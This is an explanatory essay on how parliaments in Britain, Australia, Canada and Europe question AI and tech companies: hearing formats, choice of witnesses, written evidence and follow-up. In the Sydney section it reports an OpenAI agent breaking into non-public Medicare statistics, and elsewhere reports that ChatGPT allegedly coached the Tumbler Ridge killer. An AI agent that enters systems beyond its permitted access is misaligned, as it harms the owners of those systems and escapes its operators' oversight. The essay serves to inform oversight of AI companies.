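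A summons works much better on someone who is already in the country. In November 2018, the American businessman Ted Kramer visited London carrying internal Facebook documents that his company had obtained in a lawsuit and that a California court had sealed. The Commons committee investigating disinformation sent an official to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and Kramer eventually complied. The committee published about 250 pages of them the following month.

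The UK also has one head of a leading AI developer within reach, because Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind from London.

Headlines often make parliaments' powers to question companies sound stronger than they are. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described a British committee's September 2026 request as a summons, but the committee had only invited the companies.

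### Meta's answer about Australians' posts

On 11 September 2024, an Australian Senate committee on AI questioned Melinda Claybaugh, Meta's global privacy policy director, about the data Meta used to train its models. She told the chair, Labor senator Tony Sheldon, that the company used public data. According to *Meta's Admission of Systematic Data Scraping Since 2007*, she at first denied that Meta took photos and text from Facebook or Instagram profiles, but then said that it did if the user had made them public.

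Greens senator David Shoebridge asked her whether Meta had taken every public photo and text since 2007 "unless you have consciously set those posts to private". "Correct," she replied, according to InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI*. Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI* noted that earlier reports had suggested Meta would not start using Australians' posts until June 2024.

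Shoebridge's question worked because he excluded private posts himself. Until then, Claybaugh could deny that Meta took people's posts because "posts" might include private ones.

The same thing happened with children's photos. Claybaugh first said that Meta did not use data from the accounts of people under 18. AAP's *Meta admits scraping Aussie data to train AI tools* reports that, under further questioning, she said it did use photos of children that adults had posted publicly. Her first answer covered only children's own accounts, but most parents would want to know whether Meta used any photos of their children.

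She also explained that Australians had no general way to opt out because Australian law, unlike European law, did not require Meta to offer one.

Other answers frustrated the committee. When it reported that November, Sheldon said that watching Amazon, Meta and Google dodge questions had been "like sitting through a cheap magic trick". The government replied on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026), more than a year after the final report, although governments are supposed to answer Senate committees within three months.

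### OpenAI apologises in Sydney

Two years later, Australian legislators had a more serious incident to ask about. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

A Senate inquiry led by the Greens asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to appear on 1 October. Their companies replied that the invitation had come too late, and Stan reports that it had arrived only the week before. The objection was fair because the Senate's rules entitle witnesses to reasonable notice, though three weeks' notice would have removed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did fly to Sydney to appear on 6 October before a different committee, drawn from both houses and chaired by a Labor member.

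Pearlman (2026) writes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to attend the Sydney hearing. According to Stan, that committee had never asked for him.

Kwon began with an apology and said that OpenAI's response had not been good enough. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but had since learned that it was better to tell people early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. That answer matters because it means the government depended on the company to report its own break-in. Kwon said that OpenAI would welcome a law requiring such reports.

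Kwon also said that OpenAI now used a "low double-digit percentage" of its total computing power to improve its models' alignment. Five US senators had asked about a similar share in 2024 but did not get a number. Kwon's figure is hard to check because he doesn't seem to have defined which work counted or said what the share had been before. Still, the amount of computing power could easily exceed what OpenAI pledged in 2023, since that pledge covered only the computing power the company had secured by then.

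Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. He said that Anthropic would have told the government about a breach within days. Members could have asked how the company had looked, since its first search for break-ins that summer had missed one.

Australian law may make such candour easier because it largely prevents anyone from using a witness's testimony to a parliamentary committee against that witness in an Australian court. The government was considering whether OpenAI had broken the law, so this protection was valuable, though an American court might not respect it. The protection probably doesn't explain the apology, because OpenAI had already apologised in a blog post and Kwon repeated the apology to reporters outside, where he was not protected.

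In November, the committee recommended more than 40 changes in a report that covers a new safety regulator and payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. In December, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra too. Members could use those messages to check Kwon's account and to ask ministers what they did after OpenAI's email arrived.

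### OpenAI's written evidence in the UK

OpenAI (2024) made its best-known statement to the British Parliament in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. The company said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that a model trained only on out-of-copyright books and drawings would not meet people's needs.

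The company wrote this voluntarily. To make the strongest case for flexible copyright rules, it included an admission that artists and publishers have quoted ever since. They could quote the exact words because the Lords published the document. Companies sometimes disclose more when they argue for a policy in writing than they would under hostile questioning, when their witnesses are trying to be careful.

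Commons committees also question companies by letter. In September 2025, the Treasury Committee asked six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their role in supplying AI to banks and other financial firms and how the UK should regulate AI, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025).

### Four companies in one hour

The Commons business committee held its main session on frontier AI on 13 October 2026. UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of about an hour each. The first consisted of researchers and former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI. The second consisted of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the third of the director of the UK's AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants.

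This order of witnesses was better than what Congress managed in 2026. Members put the former employees' evidence to the companies immediately, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), whereas Josh Hawley's September panel in Washington had critics but nobody from the companies. The one flaw in the British order was that the institute's director spoke last. If he contradicted a company about how it cooperated with his testers, its witness had already finished.

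The hour was also too short. The committee has 11 members, and the four companies shared 60 minutes, which left 15 minutes for each, including questions. The chair could let a member continue as long as he liked, but only by taking time from the others.

Three weeks earlier, the committee had published its invitations and some likely questions in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). Members wanted to know whether the law should require safety tests before release, whether companies accepted compulsory incident reporting, and what would stop competition from weakening safety. A company can answer all of these sensible questions without disclosing anything about its models. The committee could have added one that companies would need to research, such as how many times their agents had entered someone else's systems in the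 past year.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks after the session. The committee identified ten gaps in British AI policy and warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the government will get access to new models before release or be told about incidents. The AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer agrees.

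British committees can also get information about companies by questioning the government. The Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face incident in a letter published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). On 30 November, the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read out part of a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, in which the institute warned that companies were doing this and that there was evidence it was speeding up development. According to Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham promised to publish the letter that afternoon. Members of Congress have no regular chance to question a president like this.

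### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it had seen no sign of credible or imminent planning. Canadians learned this from the *Wall Street Journal* ten days after the shooting.

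Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, was the first Canadian official to question OpenAI in person. He called its representatives to Ottawa, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). They met on 24 February. Two days later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. In the letter, OpenAI promised immediate changes and wrote that it would have reported the messages to the police under its new rules, according to Osman's *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026).

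OpenAI's admission was significant, and it came much faster than most answers to a legislature. A minister who can propose a law has more influence over a company than a backbench member. But the public got OpenAI's letter without a transcript of the questions that led to it. A committee could have asked how many other accounts OpenAI had banned for discussing violence, and how many of them it would now report. Police could confirm at least some of those reports.

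Solomon also planned to meet Altman himself the following week, soon after the shooting, according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026). An Australian committee later heard from Altman's chief strategy officer instead.

In September, news reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge killer. Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, though it wasn't clear whether he meant a new law or an existing bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and keep the chat records, which would show how the model had responded, sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The company argued that conversations with AI deserve the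 same free-speech protection as books and video games.

OpenAI may have good privacy reasons for not releasing such records. A Canadian committee could offer to read them in private, but it would have trouble compelling an American company to send them. The British committee got Facebook's sealed papers only because Kramer had brought them to London.

On 26 January, shortly before the shooting, the Canadian Commons ethics committee heard from Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. The chair gave him five minutes for an opening statement, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Adler had left OpenAI at the end of 2024, so he couldn't have seen first-hand how it handled an account that it banned in June 2025.

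### Mark Zuckerberg in Brussels

The European Parliament's questioning of Mark Zuckerberg in May 2018 shows how a bad format can waste a chief executive's visit. The head of Facebook came to Brussels after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data. The leaders of the political groups spent about an hour asking all their questions before he answered any, and he then had less than half an hour to reply.

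Zuckerberg grouped the questions into themes and chose what to say about each. Philippe Lamberts, a Green member, complained that he had asked six yes-or-no questions and received no answers. Zuckerberg acknowledged that he had left many specific questions unanswered, and Facebook later sent written replies.

The members had prepared some hard questions, including whether Facebook should be broken up. But nobody could follow up until the session was nearly over, and Zuckerberg could skip a question without having to refuse to answer it. Claybaugh, who was much less senior, gave a plainer answer in Australia because Shoebridge could reply to her at once.

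### Who the companies send

Parliaments outside the US have mostly questioned AI companies' policy staff, while Congress has heard from chief executives. In London in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each sent their head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Meta sent its vice-president for global policy. When the Lords Communications and Digital Committee began its inquiry into language models in 2023, the developer on the panel, Stability AI, was represented by its head of public policy, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

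Anthropic's witness in London was Lord Booth-Smith, a former chief of staff to the prime minister Rishi Sunak. A Commons committee can't summon a member of the House of Lords, so he attended by choice. Facebook also sent a peer, Lord Allan, when Zuckerberg refused to appear before a Commons committee in 2018. There is no sign that either company chose its witness because peers can't be summoned, and a former Downing Street official is an obvious person to hire for such work. But a committee that wants to be able to compel answers would need to ask for another employee as well.

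Policy staff can explain a company's rules, which laws it supports and what it has published. That was enough for the questions about Meta's training data, because privacy policy was Claybaugh's job. But policy staff usually can't describe an unpublished test firsthand or promise to delay a release. They are also practised at answering politicians, so they may reveal less than an engineer who answers clumsily.

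Anthropic chose better witnesses in Sydney. Orr could speak about what the company's safeguards team had searched, while Jeffrey Bleich, a former US ambassador to Australia, spoke more generally about risk and policy. A committee that can't get the chief executive can ask for a similar pair, with one witness who does the technical work and another who has the authority to make promises.

### State hearings on AI bills

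American state legislatures are closer to the companies, but their hearings on bills can be even shorter than those in Congress. In California, committees usually allow each side two main witnesses with a few minutes each, which is too little time to examine a company's safety claims. Other people then state their name, organisation and position on the bill.

The written record is better. A committee's analysis of a bill lists the organisations that have registered support or opposition, and companies often send letters requesting specific changes. In the 2024 debate over SB 1047, readers could compare Anthropic's requests with the amended bill.

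### Which practices Congress could copy

Congress could copy the British order of witnesses without changing any law, and the order would work even better if the government's testers spoke before the companies. It would also help to number the questions in the transcript, as the British do. *Guardrails for growth* cites these numbers in its footnotes, so a reader who doubts the committee's account of an answer can look it up.

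Australian committees also publish corrections separately. A witness at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2025 sent a clarification, which the committee received on 17 October. Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* lists it by name and date. An executive can correct a wrong answer without hiding the original.

A US Senate committee could let one member keep questioning a witness until the witness answers, if the other members agreed. House committees could use their 30-minute periods more often.

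Congress would find it much harder to copy Australia's legal protection for testimony, which the UK and Canada also have in some form. It would have to pass a law to stop plaintiffs from using an executive's answers, and people harmed by an AI system would have good reason to object. Parliaments outside the US also cannot give themselves power over executives in California.

Legislators can use testimony given in other countries. Kwon has told Australia roughly how much of its computing power OpenAI uses for alignment. Members in London, Ottawa or Washington could ask OpenAI for the exact percentage, the date it applied and the work it covered, and ask Anthropic and Google for the same details.
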